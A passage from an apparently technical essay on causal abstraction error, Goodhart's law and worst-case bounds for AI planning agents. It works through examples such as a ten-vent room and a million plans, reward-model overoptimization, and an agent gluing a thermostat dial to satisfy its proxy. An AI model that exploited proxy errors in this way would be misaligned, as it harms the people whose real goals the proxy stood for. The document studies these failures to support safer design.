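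The measure that interpretability researchers use most directly is interchange intervention accuracy, which tests whether a network implements a simple algorithm they believe it implements. They run the network on one input, replace some of its internal values with the values those parts take on another input, and make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm. The accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this on a small network that receives two pairs of shapes and outputs true when the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. They set its weights by hand to implement the algorithm and checked every case, including 531,441 with two simultaneous swaps. The outputs agreed in all of them.

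Perfect accuracy over every case is also a worst-case result, because the models agree on all of them. An accuracy of 99.9% on the same cases would leave about 530 disagreements, and we could not tell from that figure where they are. This matters little to a researcher who wants to know roughly how a network works, because the researcher draws the swaps and nothing in the experiment searches for ones on which the models disagree. The figure is much less useful as evidence about inputs that somebody has selected to make the network fail.

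| Measure | Over actions | Over contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case distance, Beckers and colleagues | maximum | maximum |
| Context-averaged distance, same paper | maximum | average |
| Large-error probability, same paper | maximum | share of contexts with a gap of β or more |
| Implementation-averaged distance, same paper | maximum over high-level actions, average over ways of carrying them out | average |
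| Rischel's interventional consistency error | maximum | compares distributions that mix all contexts |
| Interchange intervention accuracy, Geiger and colleagues | average | none, since the interventions set the network's input |
| *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* | average | worst distribution near the measured one |

### Protection against noise

The method in the last row comes closest to a worst-case guarantee for abstractions learned from data. Felekis and colleagues published it in 2025 and revised it in January 2026. They start from the fact that a map learned under one set of conditions may fail under another. By an environment they mean a probability distribution over contexts, that is, over the noise that enters each model from outside. Earlier learning methods assumed that the environment stays fixed. The opposite extreme demands agreement in every possible environment,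 which nobody could learn from finite data. Felekis and colleagues demand it for all environments within a radius ε of the one in the data:

min over τ of [ max over environments within ε of the average over interventions of the error ]

The distance between environments is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. An algorithm alternates between shifting the noise to increase the error and adjusting τ to reduce it. The method requires τ to be linear, and it requires knowing ω and the causal graphs of both models, or having good estimates of them.

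One theorem suggests how large the radius ε should be for it to contain the true environment with high probability. The radius shrinks as data accumulate, but slowly when there are many variables. With six variables, halving it takes about 64 times as many samples.

Another theorem limits the error of the learned map. For an intervention ι, let Z_ι be the table of gaps between the translated low-level samples and their high-level counterparts in the data, and let ‖Z_ι‖ be its overall size, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Let r_L and r_H be the total amounts by which the noise samples of the two models may shift, and ‖τ‖ the most by which τ can stretch a vector. Then the worst average loss over all permitted shifts is at most:

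average over ι of ( r_H + ‖Z_ι‖ + r_L · ‖τ‖ )²

For example, if the gaps in the data have size 3, each model's noise may shift by 1 and τ at most doubles lengths, the loss is 9 on the original data and at most (1 + 3 + 2)² = 36 after the worst shift. The proof first lets the adversary pick a new shift for each intervention, where the definition allows only a single shift for all of them. This can only increase the loss, for the same reason that an agent does more damage if it sees the context before it acts. The worst shift of the high-level noise then points directly away from the existing gap and adds r_H, and a shift of the low-level noise passes through τ and adds at most r_L · ‖τ‖. (A supporting lemma claims that this is the exact maximum for each intervention. The argument given for the last step shows only that it is an upper limit, but the theorem needs no more.)

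Felekis and colleagues tested the method on a three-variable model of smoking, tar and cancer, on linear and nonlinear versions of a larger lung cancer simulation, on real data from battery manufacturing, and on coloured images of handwritten digits. They compared it with earlier methods while adding random noise to a growing fraction of the test samples. The table gives the average error and its standard deviation with noise added to every sample.

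| Method | Battery data | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on observational data, first variant | 3034.8 ± 2129.3 | 2951.3 ± 51.7 |
| Least squares on observational data, second variant | 3330.9 ± 3238.0 | 470.7 ± 8.5 |
| Map between averaged distributions | 357.4 ± 144.9 | 15348.5 ± 629.4 |
| Same training with ε = 0 | 320.2 ± 148.2 | 22200.7 ± 1492.7 |
| Robust method, ε from the theorem | 297.2 ± 167.8 | 215.0 ± 8.5 |
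| Robust method, best ε | 268.4 ± 141.8 | 48.2 ± 0.6 |

On the digit data, training without protection gives about a hundred times the error of the robust method at the theorem's recommended radius, and the best older method gives more than twice the robust method's error. On the battery data, the improvement from 320 to 297 is small compared with standard deviations of around 150. The last row uses the radius that performed best in each setting, which nobody would know in advance.

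In the linear simulations, the unprotected version (ε = 0) did slightly better than the robust one when there was little or no corruption, but worse as the corruption grew. In the nonlinear simulation the robust method won even on clean data, which Felekis and colleagues attribute to the unprotected version overfitting its training conditions. The radius can also be wrong for the kind of failure that occurs. In one test on the linear lung cancer simulation, they corrupted ω by assigning some low-level interventions to the wrong high-level ones. With the theorem's radius, the robust method had an error of 459.1, against 305.5 for the unprotected version. With the best radius, which was far larger, its error was 304.1, about the same as with no protection.

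The measure therefore takes a maximum over the noise but an average over the interventions. Felekis and colleagues chose this average for computational practicality, and their tests also report averages over interventions. Their smoking example shows how averaging can hide an error. The coarse model includes smoking and cancer but not tar. The list of interventions has two low-level ways to carry out "no smoking", one of which only sets smoking to zero while the other also sets tar to one. It has three ways to carry out "smoking", including one that sets tar to zero. Leaving the system alone is the sixth intervention. With equal weights, an error that occurs only for a non-smoker with tar in the lungs counts for a sixth of its size. An agent that can control tar directly can choose that case every time, just as the agent with ten vents can choose the cold corner.

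Replacing the average in the objective with a maximum would be a small change. The proof bounds the loss for each intervention separately before averaging, so the same argument bounds the loss for the worst intervention by the largest of the squared terms. The training problem would remain convex, because a maximum of convex functions is convex, so the search for τ could not get stuck in a false minimum. The guarantee would cover any listed intervention the agent chose, but not interventions missing from the list.

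The guarantee would still not cover an agent that observes the context. Once the agent has seen the exact context, all the probability lies on that context, and this distribution is far from the measured one. To include even the nearest such distribution, ε would have to be at least as large as the overall standard deviation of the noise. The theorem's radius accounts for limited samples, so it shrinks towards zero as people collect more data, and the guarantee covers fewer of the situations in which a well-informed agent acts.

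## Why a search for high value finds the errors

All the measures of abstraction error above take the actions from a list or a distribution that somebody fixed in advance. A planning agent compares the scores of many actions and takes the highest. An action can score highly because it is good or because its score is wrong, so the winner of the comparison tends to have a larger error than an action picked at random. Let E stand for the total error P − U, so that every prediction is the true value plus an error:

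P = U + E

The argument that a strong search ends badly has four premises:

1. The agent ranks actions by P and takes the one at the top.
2. It compares many actions.
3. Some of the actions it can carry out have a large positive E.
4. Those errors are large compared with the differences in U between actions.

If all four conditions hold, an overvalued action will probably rank first and the agent will carry it out, but each condition can fail.

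The first premise holds by design for an agent that plans in M_H. For one that plans in an accurate M_L, the same argument applies with T in place of P and the translation error in place of E. Neither agent has to find the exact maximum. Any rule that makes high-scoring actions more likely also favours actions with positive errors, and so does a person who asks an AI for fifty plans and approves the one that looks best. Errors affect the choice only through their differences between actions. The agent prefers action a to action b exactly when E(a) − E(b) is greater than U(b) − U(a), so if the human model overrated every room by 50 points, the agent would choose just as well.

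The number of actions an agent samples is the simplest measure of how widely it searches, but it can understate the optimization pressure. A planner that follows the slope of P uphill, or solves for its maximum directly, can reach an action that random sampling would almost never find, so the rarity of such actions protects only against searches that work by sampling.

Whether an agent can take overvalued actions depends on what it controls, such as a radiator or ten vents. Such actions are more likely to be available as agents gain new ways to act, because the human model was built around what people could already do.

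The argument depends mostly on the premise about the size of the errors. If plans differ by 50 points in true value and no error exceeds one point, the agent will rank most plans correctly and confuse only those that are nearly equal. An error can lift a terrible plan above a good one only if it is at least as large as the gap between them.

### A million plans

The average error is a poor guide to what a search will find, as an example with invented numbers shows. An agent has a million plans. For all but ten of them, U is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the human model is exactly right, so P = U. The other ten have P = 100 and U = −100. Each of those ten has an error of 200, so the average error is 10 × 200 / 1,000,000 = 0.002.

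The agent draws n plans at random, with replacement, and carries out the one with the highest P. The chance that it draws at least one of the ten bad plans is q = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ. If it draws none, it gets the best of n ordinary plans, which is worth n/(n + 1) on average. The expected true value is therefore (1 − q) · n/(n + 1) − 100q.

| Plans compared | Chance of drawing a bad plan | Expected P of the winner | Expected U of the winner |
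|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.98 | −0.01 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 10.4 | −8.6 |
| All of them | 100% | 100 | −100 |

Comparing more plans raises the expected true value at first, to a peak of about 0.94 at around 30 plans. Beyond that, the small chance of a disaster outweighs the shrinking gains from a slightly better ordinary plan. The expected P keeps rising, so the agent can't detect the decline from its own forecasts.

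Testing might not reveal the problem either. When the search covers 1,000 plans, 99 searches in 100 still return an excellent plan, so someone who tested it twenty times would have about an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The agent's choice depends only on the order of the scores, so the agent would choose the ten bad plans exactly as often if they had P = 1.01 instead of 100. A score of 100 among scores below 1 might be an obvious warning sign, but with P = 1.01 the average error would be about 0.001, and the winner would look like a slight improvement on the runner-up.

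The example assumes that the overvalued plans are disastrous. If they instead had P = 100 and U = 0.4, a full search would end at U = 0.4, which is worse than the 0.5 of a random plan but not disastrous. The average error would still be about 0.001.

### Overvalued, undervalued and tied

Such an agent searches for plans with high scores, so describing it as seeking out the errors in its model, as people sometimes do, is too loose. If the ten bad plans had U = −100 and P = 0.5, their errors would still be large, about 100 each, but an agent that compared more than a handful of plans would nearly always choose an ordinary plan with a higher score.

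Negative errors instead make the agent pass over rooms like the one with the warm chair. The agent can miss a lot of value if the undervalued action was much better than the rest, but it can still take the best of the others.

Where τ lumps states together, the agent is indifferent between them, as the M_H planner is between the four rooms with a mean of 21 °C. Indifference sounds harmless, but it leaves the choice to whatever breaks the tie. Suppose the agent picks at random among all settings of the ten cells with a mean of 21 °C and no cell outside the range from −50 °C to 300 °C. Only about 7% of these settings put the person in cell 5 anywhere between 15 °C and 27 °C, and only about 3% do that and also keep the pipe above freezing. (As before, nothing privileges this distribution. A fan heater would do far better.)

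A side cost can also break the tie. Suppose cell 10 is against the outer wall on a frosty night. If the heater's fan runs, the air mixes and every cell reaches 21 °C. If the fan is off, cell 10 falls to −15 °C while the others reach 25 °C. V deducts one point for the fan's electricity, which is a real expense for people. The even room therefore has P = 99 and the cold-corner room has P = 100, so the agent switches the fan off, saving one point of electricity but losing 40 points through plumbing damage. A deduction of 0.01 points would have led to the same choice.

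Costs don't always favor such states. Heat spreads by itself, so on a mild day a frozen corner would need refrigeration, and the cheapest way to reach a mean of 21 °C would leave the room's temperature fairly even. Still, the cheapest plan that satisfies P can't cost more than the cheapest plan that also protects everything τ leaves out, because the second plan satisfies P too. If protecting the omitted things adds any cost, the agent won't do it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make the general claim that when a proxy omits features people care about, optimization will accept arbitrarily large damage to those features for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. That is right if such trades exist, but on the mild day they don't.

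### Four ways for a score and a goal to come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal but can act only on a proxy, and admits only states where the proxy exceeds a threshold. Here the goal is U and the proxy is P, or T for an agent that plans in M_L. All four mechanisms can occur in the ten-cell room.

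Noise alone is enough to cause *regressional* Goodhart. The human model's forecast will be a few points too high for some rooms and too low for others, because it ignores what the person is wearing or whether they slept well. When the agent selects a high P, it selects partly for true value and partly for noise that happens to raise P. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

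In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The model may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a slight curve, so that its error is tiny in the observed region and grows outside it. For example, M_H predicts comfort from the mean temperature, but the person feels only the air in cell 5. These two temperatures differ by perhaps a degree with a radiator, but can differ by a hundred with ten vents. The world may also behave differently past some point, as water does at 0 °C. Someone who has seen only rooms above freezing could have a perfect model of those rooms and still be wrong about what happens to the pipe below freezing.

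*Causal* Goodhart requires the agent to intervene and break the link that made the proxy informative. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In the room, suppose people have noticed that someone comfortable leaves the thermostat dial alone, so τ outputs "comfortable" whenever nobody has touched the dial for an hour. This works until the agent glues the dial in place, after which τ outputs "comfortable" whether or not the person is.

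Causal abstraction offers some protection here because it compares the effects of interventions instead of correlations. If "glue the dial" is an allowed action and τ also reports the temperature of cell 5, the test will show that the two parts of τ's output can stop matching. But if τ reports comfort only through the dial, a test of agreement between the two routes can't detect the problem, because M_H will correctly predict that gluing the dial leads to an untouched dial.

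A learned score can get this kind of fault from its training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers reward models, networks trained to predict how people would rate an AI's answers. If informative answers are both longer and better, the reward model may learn to reward length, and optimizing against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Suppose the AI chooses among plans submitted by contractors, and a plan's score P is its true value U plus X, a feature that raises the score without making the plan better. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent that selects on the product of its own goal and X. A contractor who does this submits plans where his profit and X are both high or both low. The AI then picks a plan with a high P, which tends to have a high X and therefore a high profit.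 The contractor needs to know how the AI scores plans but doesn't need to influence its choice. Demski and Garrabrant add that the adversary can also arise within the search, because a large and rich enough space of plans is bound to contain some that carry out adversarial strategies of their own.

The categories are not tidy. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of the list, argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that "regressional" does not feel like something the original law was about. The million plans are also hard to classify. They fit the extremal case best, because P tracks U perfectly below 1 and fails completely above it, but the ten bad plans were already in the reference distribution.

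Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the mechanisms tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. If so, someone who tests a weak search will mostly find noise, and may correct for it and believe the problem is solved.

### How the tails decide the outcome

How much damage a search does depends on how common large errors are and on which actions have them. Take the mildest case first. Across the available actions, U and E are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σU and σe, and the average error is zero. Among actions with a given P, the error then accounts, on average, for this share of the amount by which P exceeds its mean:

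σe² / (σU² + σe²)

If σU is 2 and σe is 1, the error's share is a fifth, so an action that scores 10 points above average is about 8 points better in U. A wider search finds a higher P, and U rises with it.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to errors that are correlated with U. If U has variance a, E has variance b and their covariance is c, then the expected U of actions that score above a high threshold m is approximately:

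(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

They assume that a is greater than b, which guarantees that a + c is positive. The formula only requires a + c to be positive, meaning that P and U are positively correlated to begin with. In this case, which they call benign, the correlation between P and U goes to zero among the top actions because those actions have nearly the same P, but U keeps rising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows how slowly the correlation fades when the errors are independent. If σe is a tenth of σU, P remains a useful guide until the agent is selecting roughly the top one in 5 × 10²¹.

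Other distributions give worse results. Suppose U is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and E is independent of U. When the agent finds an action with P well above 1, some of the score must be error. A U of 1 instead of 0 helps the action reach that score only by reducing the error it needs by 1.

With normal errors, the probability of an error falls ever more steeply as its size grows. The advantage of needing a smaller error to pass the threshold therefore keeps growing, and U approaches 1 as the threshold rises. With exponential errors, every extra unit of error reduces the probability by the same factor, so the advantage is constant and the expected U stops changing above a threshold of 1. If the average error is 0.1, the expected U stays at about 0.90 however hard the agent searches. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further optimization neither helps nor harms.

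If errors follow a power law, doubling the size of an error always divides its probability by the same number. An error of 11 is then nearly as likely as one of 10, so a high U gives hardly any advantage, and the expected U falls back. The table uses El-Mhamdi and Hoang's set-up with errors of at least 0.01, where the chance of an error larger than x is (0.01/x)^2.5.

| Threshold for P | Fraction of actions above it | Their expected U |
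|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1 in 150 | 0.98 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 4,900 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 in 232,000 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 1 in 36 million | 0.52 |

Over all actions, the correlation between P and U is about 0.999, yet an agent that uses P to select one action in 36 million does barely better than one that picks at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the falling stretch a strong Goodhart's law. They also show that if U follows a power law too, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If large true values are more common than large errors of the same size, P predicts U very well among the actions with the highest P.

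When the error is independent of U, as in all of these cases, the average U of actions that reach a given score never falls below the overall average. This holds for any distribution, because a better action always has at least as good a chance of reaching that score as a worse one. An independent error can therefore make a search useless, but not worse on average than picking at random. For a search to end in disaster, large overvaluations have to occur mainly among bad actions.

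El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case of this dependence in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of U, so checking those two statistics would not reveal the problem. But the error's tail is slightly thicker for worse values of U, and they prove that the expected U falls without limit as the threshold for P rises.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give a case in which U is never negative and averages 1, and the errors are largest where U is smallest. Among actions with P above 100, the expected U is about 0.001 if the error's tail has shape 2.5 and about 0.0001 if it has shape 3. The result is worse with shape 3 even though that tail is lighter, so how the errors relate to U can matter more than how heavy their tail is.

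Abstraction errors probably do depend on U in this harmful way. People form their concepts in ordinary circumstances, and those concepts fail in unusual ones. Comfort and working pipes need a narrow range of conditions, so most unusual rooms are bad. Errors also depend on U if V has a maximum, such as the 100 points for a room. Many actions can reach that maximum, and for all of them E = 100 − U, so worse rooms have larger errors.

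El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommender system whose designers have a slightly wrong causal model. The user's tastes shift quite easily towards whatever the system shows them, and the designers' model underestimates this. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the predicted and true satisfaction scores had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true score was 56,539, but the candidate with the highest predicted score had a true score of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say this toy simulation should not count as compelling evidence that the law applies in practice. A later section covers experiments with trained systems, which are better evidence.

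### The optimizer's curse and its correction

Decision analysts found the regressional version of the problem in business decisions. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Although each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high.

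If three options all have a true value of zero and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With thirty options it averages about 2, and with a million only about 4.9, because normal errors are rarely much larger.

Real differences between the options reduce the curse, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction fixes a mistake in the simulation. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the original 0.22, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the decision maker picks the best option 98% of the time.

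A decision maker can be disappointed without losing anything by her choice. When all three options are worth zero, she gets zero whichever one she takes, and her only mistake is expecting more.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the decision maker states a prior probability distribution over the true values and says how accurate the estimates are. She then uses Bayes' rule to calculate each option's posterior mean, which is its average true value given the estimates, and picks the option with the highest one. Because the posterior mean already takes every estimate into account, and the choice depends only on the estimates, choosing adds no further bias. In the normal case, the correction removes exactly the share due to error.

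If every estimate is equally reliable, the correction shrinks them all by the same factor and the ranking stays the same, but if reliability differs, the best choice can change. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten labelled boxes of gold coins. The first is labelled 50, and the label is exact. Each of the other nine labels is the true number plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box labelled 60 looks best, but all nine hold 45 coins, fewer than the first box.

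A Bayesian could roughly work this out from the labels alone. The labels vary about as much as the dice alone would make them vary, so the contents of the nine boxes must be nearly the same. Shrinking 60 towards the average label of 48.6 gives about 49.4, just under the certain 50.

Correcting estimates with a prior could help with abstraction error. An agent that expected M_H to be reliable for fairly even rooms and unreliable for strange ones would lower its estimates for the strange rooms and choose an even one. The correction can recover a true value almost completely. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each measurement is off by exactly 10, up or down with equal probability. A reading of 10.3 then almost certainly means a true value of 0.3, because 20.3 is practically impossible.

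Demski and Garrabrant object that the calculation is often intractable, and that it can be trusted only if the prior is realizable, meaning that one of the hypotheses it covers is true. The example of the million plans shows how a reasonable-looking prior can fail. Suppose the agent knows the mean and variance of the ordinary plans' true values, and also the mean and variance of the errors (0.002 and 0.4), but assumes that both distributions are normal. For a plan with P = 100, Bayes' rule then gives an expected true value of about 17.7. This is more than 80% below P, but the agent still ranks the plan far above every ordinary plan, even though its true value is −100. If the agent's prior had allowed for a few disastrous plans with inflated scores, it would have rejected all ten.

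Search makes this worse because it selects the plan that scores best under that particular prior. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that any prior could account for the problems with proposals that a search has optimized against it, and point out that nobody would trust a human judge in that position.

More data may not help either. *AISC team report*, a write-up on limiting optimization, notes that optimal actions usually lie outside the regions where designers have much data about true value, so the agent has to rely on its prior where that prior is least tested. A related problem in statistics is that a misspecified model's estimates still converge as data accumulate, but often to something other than the quantity of interest (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026, *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*).

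One alternative is to correct the scores from experience. If plans that scored above 0.99 have turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, the agent can mark down all such plans without knowing why they were overrated. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* discusses this kind of calibration as a property one might want to guarantee even when no hypothesis is true. But it requires a track record, so it doesn't help if the agent's first plan with P = 100 is a catastrophe.

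Maier and colleagues go further and argue for limiting optimization as a matter of principle. They reason that people can't write down their true goal mathematically, so they can't know the tail of the error or say in advance at what point further optimization starts to do harm. They also consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default for general-purpose AI.

The default seems less certain than that, since the theorems cover a few families of distributions and some of the outcomes are benign. People can also learn something about the error without writing U down, by judging rooms one at a time. Such samples reveal the common errors, but somebody would have to draw and judge about 100,000 of them on average to see even one of the ten bad plans.

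## What a worst-case error bound guarantees

A search can find a badly overvalued action only if one exists. Ten of the million plans each had an error of 200, but the average error was only 0.002. A worst-case bound would have to be at least 200, because it must hold for every action the agent can take, including whichever one the search finds.

Suppose that P(a) and U(a) never differ by more than ε for any available action a. Let a* be the action with the highest true value and â the one with the highest score, which the agent picks. Then:

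1. U(â) ≥ P(â) − ε, because the error at â is at most ε.
2. P(â) ≥ P(a*), because â has the highest score.
3. P(a*) ≥ U(a*) − ε, because the error at a* is at most ε.

Together these give U(â) ≥ U(a*) − 2ε, so the agent loses at most 2ε of true value relative to the best available action. The proof doesn't depend on the number of actions or the search method, so the guarantee is the same for ten candidates as for a billion, and for random sampling as for a planner that follows the gradient of P. A wider search can still choose a worse action than a narrower one, but by at most 2ε, because the narrower search's choice is still among the candidates.

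An example with two actions shows that the 2ε bound on the loss can't be lowered. Let ε be 10. Action A has a true value of 69.9 and a score of 59.9, and action B has a true value of 50 and a score of 60. Both errors are within the limit, but the agent picks B for its higher score and loses 19.9 points. Raising A's true value towards 70 and its score towards 60 brings the loss arbitrarily close to 20.

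The loss is this large only because the two errors have opposite signs. Let E be the error P − U. Since P(â) is at least P(a*), the loss can't exceed E(â) − E(a*). If every error lies between 48 and 52, the agent loses at most 4 points, even though ε is 52.

### From abstraction error to lost value

A worst-case abstraction error of α limits prediction error to Lα, where L is the most V can change per unit of distance. If the model's forecast of the mean temperature is never off by more than half a degree and V changes by at most 4 points per degree, prediction error is at most 2 points. An agent that plans in M_H then loses at most 4 points.

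However, that loss is measured in translated value. The three steps also work with T in place of U, and α covers only T. A guarantee about true value also needs a limit η on the translation error, and the loss is then at most 2(Lα + η). For example, if the vents can't cool any cell below freezing, α is zero, but the agent may still choose the room at 1 °C and lose 60 points of true value.

For an agent that plans in an accurate M_L, prediction error doesn't add to the loss, which is at most 2η. Beckers and colleagues give a result for when M_L is slightly wrong. Suppose M_H is an exact abstraction of the AI's model, and the AI's model always predicts low-level states to within α of the truth. Then M_H is an approximate abstraction of the real system with error kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ magnifies the AI's mistakes. If τ only takes the mean of the ten cells, and the size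 of a mistake is the largest error in any cell, k is at most 1. If τ also includes the pipe's state, and a wrong pipe state counts as a distance of 1, a mistake of 0.01 °C near freezing can make that state wrong, so k can be 100 or more. Beckers and colleagues warn that distances at the two levels may be unrelated in general.

### Where the guarantee is empty

The bound rules out an action only if that action is more than 2ε worse than the best one. True values in the room run from 0 to 100, and an agent with ten vents can produce a room with a score of 100 and a true value of 0. So ε is 100, and the bound excludes nothing because it allows a loss of up to 200 points on a 100-point scale. To exclude the worst room, ε would have to be below 50. If ε is 5, the agent won't choose a catastrophe over a decent alternative, but people can know that ε is 5 only if they know that the human model scores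 every catastrophe within five points of its true value.

A second problem is that V can jump. It gives 60 points for a mean between 19 °C and 23 °C and none outside that range. If the agent predicts 22.9 °C and the room reaches 23.1 °C, an error of 0.2 °C loses 60 points. A smaller error nearer the edge would lose as much, so no finite L exists. Replacing the jump with a slope that falls from 60 to 0 over two degrees gives an L of 30 and reduces the loss from the same error to 6 points. But if people's comfort really does change abruptly, the slope only moves the error into translation. Aiming for the middle is better. If the error is at most 0.2 °C, a forecast between 19.2 °C and 22.8 °C guarantees a real mean inside the range. This rule treats some forecasts as safer than others, which a single ε can't do.

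Errors also add up over time. The definition of α treats a whole plan as one action, so a worst-case α for entire plans already includes any build-up. Usually, though, people can check a model only over short stretches, and they have to work out what a small error at each step does to a long plan. The standard tool in reinforcement learning is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. An agent earns between 0 and 1 points per step, and each step of delay multiplies the worth of a point by a discount factor γ, so the most it can collect is 1/(1 − γ). For any fixed policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, the total that the model forecasts and the real total differ by at most:

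ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward of a step, and ε_T is the largest sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute differences between their real and modelled probabilities. A model that puts 1% of the probability on the wrong states has an ε_T of 0.02, because that 1% is missing from some states and added to others.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this limit is often far too high. The usual proof lets the model misplace fresh probability at every step without end, and the total soon passes 100%. They track instead how much the real and modelled distributions still overlap after t steps, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, and they arrive at:

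1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

With γ at 0.99 and exact rewards, the most an agent can collect is 100 points, and the two limits compare as follows.

| Probability misplaced at each step | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 10% | 990 | 90.8 |

The new limit cannot be tightened further, because a simple case reaches it exactly. In this case, a heater earns one point for every hour it runs, and future points are discounted by 1% per hour. The model assumes the heater runs forever, but the real one has a 1% chance each hour of breaking down for good. The model forecasts 100 points, while the real heater earns about 50.3 on average.

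These figures are for one policy. An agent that follows the best policy of the wrong model can lose at most twice the limit for one policy, by the same reasoning as for single actions, though Lobel and Parr don't show that the doubled figure is ever reached. At 1% per step the doubled limit is 99.5 points out of 100, so it guarantees almost nothing. Without discounting, the lemma's term for misplaced probability is ε_T · H(H − 1)/4 for a plan of H steps. Doubling the length of the plan roughly quadruples this limit but only doubles the points at stake.

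Having many states makes this worse if the error is known only for each state separately. Lobel and Parr extend their limit to agents that act through routines that each run until the agent leaves an abstract state. With 1,001 states, exact rewards and an error of 0.00001 in each discounted transition probability, the limit is again half of the maximum.

The guarantee covers only the actions included when computing the maximum error. One uncovered action is enough to break it, because that action's score can be anything and the agent picks the highest score. If the agent is restricted to the covered set A, it loses at most 2ε compared with the best action in A. But the restriction has to last, because a covered action can make uncovered ones possible later. Ordering ten vents may be harmless and have a small error, yet next month the agent can use them to make rooms that nobody considered.

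### An exact abstraction that changes the best action

The bandit research mentioned earlier includes numbers for a case in which the consistency error is zero and the agent still chooses wrongly. Zennaro and colleagues prove that an action's expected reward differs between the detailed and the coarse model by at most e + s, where e is the consistency error and s is the reward discrepancy. This sum corresponds to ε.

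One of Zennaro and colleagues' two counterexamples uses a model with two treatments and two outcomes. Swapping the labels of both keeps the probabilities consistent, so the abstraction is exact even though it calls the good outcome bad. They consider this unlikely in practice, and requiring the map to keep outcomes in order prevents it. The other counterexample still works under that requirement. In its detailed model, two actions lead to rewards of 1, 1.1 or 1.2. The coarse model maps 1 and 1.1 to 0, and 1.2 to 1.

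| Action | Reward 1 | Reward 1.1 | Reward 1.2 | Expected reward, detailed model | Expected reward, coarse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 35% | 40% | 1.115 | 0.40 |
| B | 45% | 10% | 45% | 1.100 | 0.45 |

The coarse model gives exactly the right chance of the top outcome for both actions, so e is zero. Yet B is better in the coarse model, while A is better in the detailed one. Changing the scores of the two coarse outcomes would not make the coarse model favour A, as long as the higher outcome keeps the higher score, because B always has the better chance of reaching it. The coarse model misses A's advantage because it lies within the merged outcome, which is worth 1.058 on average under A and 1.018 under B. This is translation error, as when a person freezes in a room with the right mean temperature.

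Zennaro and colleagues use the example for an agent that solves the detailed problem and applies its answer to the coarse one. The agent keeps choosing A and loses 0.05 every round, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An agent that plans in the coarse model and acts in the world makes the opposite mistake, choosing B and losing 0.015. The guarantee holds but is useless here, because s is about 0.83, which makes the bound 2(e + s) about 1.66, while the rewards span only 0.2. Most of s comes from the coarse model's different scale, which doesn't affect the agent's choice. The errors are −0.715 for A and −0.65 for B, so the loss can be at most their difference, 0.065.

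They also prove that the best action does carry over if, essentially, e + s is less than half the gap between the best action and the second best. This follows from the 2ε result, since a loss smaller than the gap must be zero. With many actions, the condition is needlessly strict. The ordinary plans among the million are about a millionth of a point apart, so choosing the second best of them would hardly matter.

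The same bound justifies the shortlist that Dyer and colleagues draw up with a coarse simulator. They prove that the coarse counterpart of the truly best action scores within 2(s + e) of the highest coarse score. In the notation used here, P(a*) ≥ U(a*) − ε ≥ U(â) − ε ≥ P(â) − 2ε. An agent that keeps every action scoring within 2ε of the top will always keep the best one, and a more careful judge can then choose among the actions kept. This seems a better use of an imperfect model than taking its top-scoring action, provided that 2ε is small enough to rule out some actions.

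Dyer and colleagues' epidemic test used a detailed simulation of ten communities of 100 people and a coarse one of four communities of 50 people, with time steps four times as long. The learner ran the coarse simulation 20 times before making 100 choices in the detailed one. Over ten repetitions, its advantage over an algorithm without a shortlist shrank as the margin grew, because a wider margin let more bad options onto the shortlist. They tried a range of margins instead of setting one from measured values of s and e, so the experiment shows that shortlisting can help but doesn't test the guarantee.

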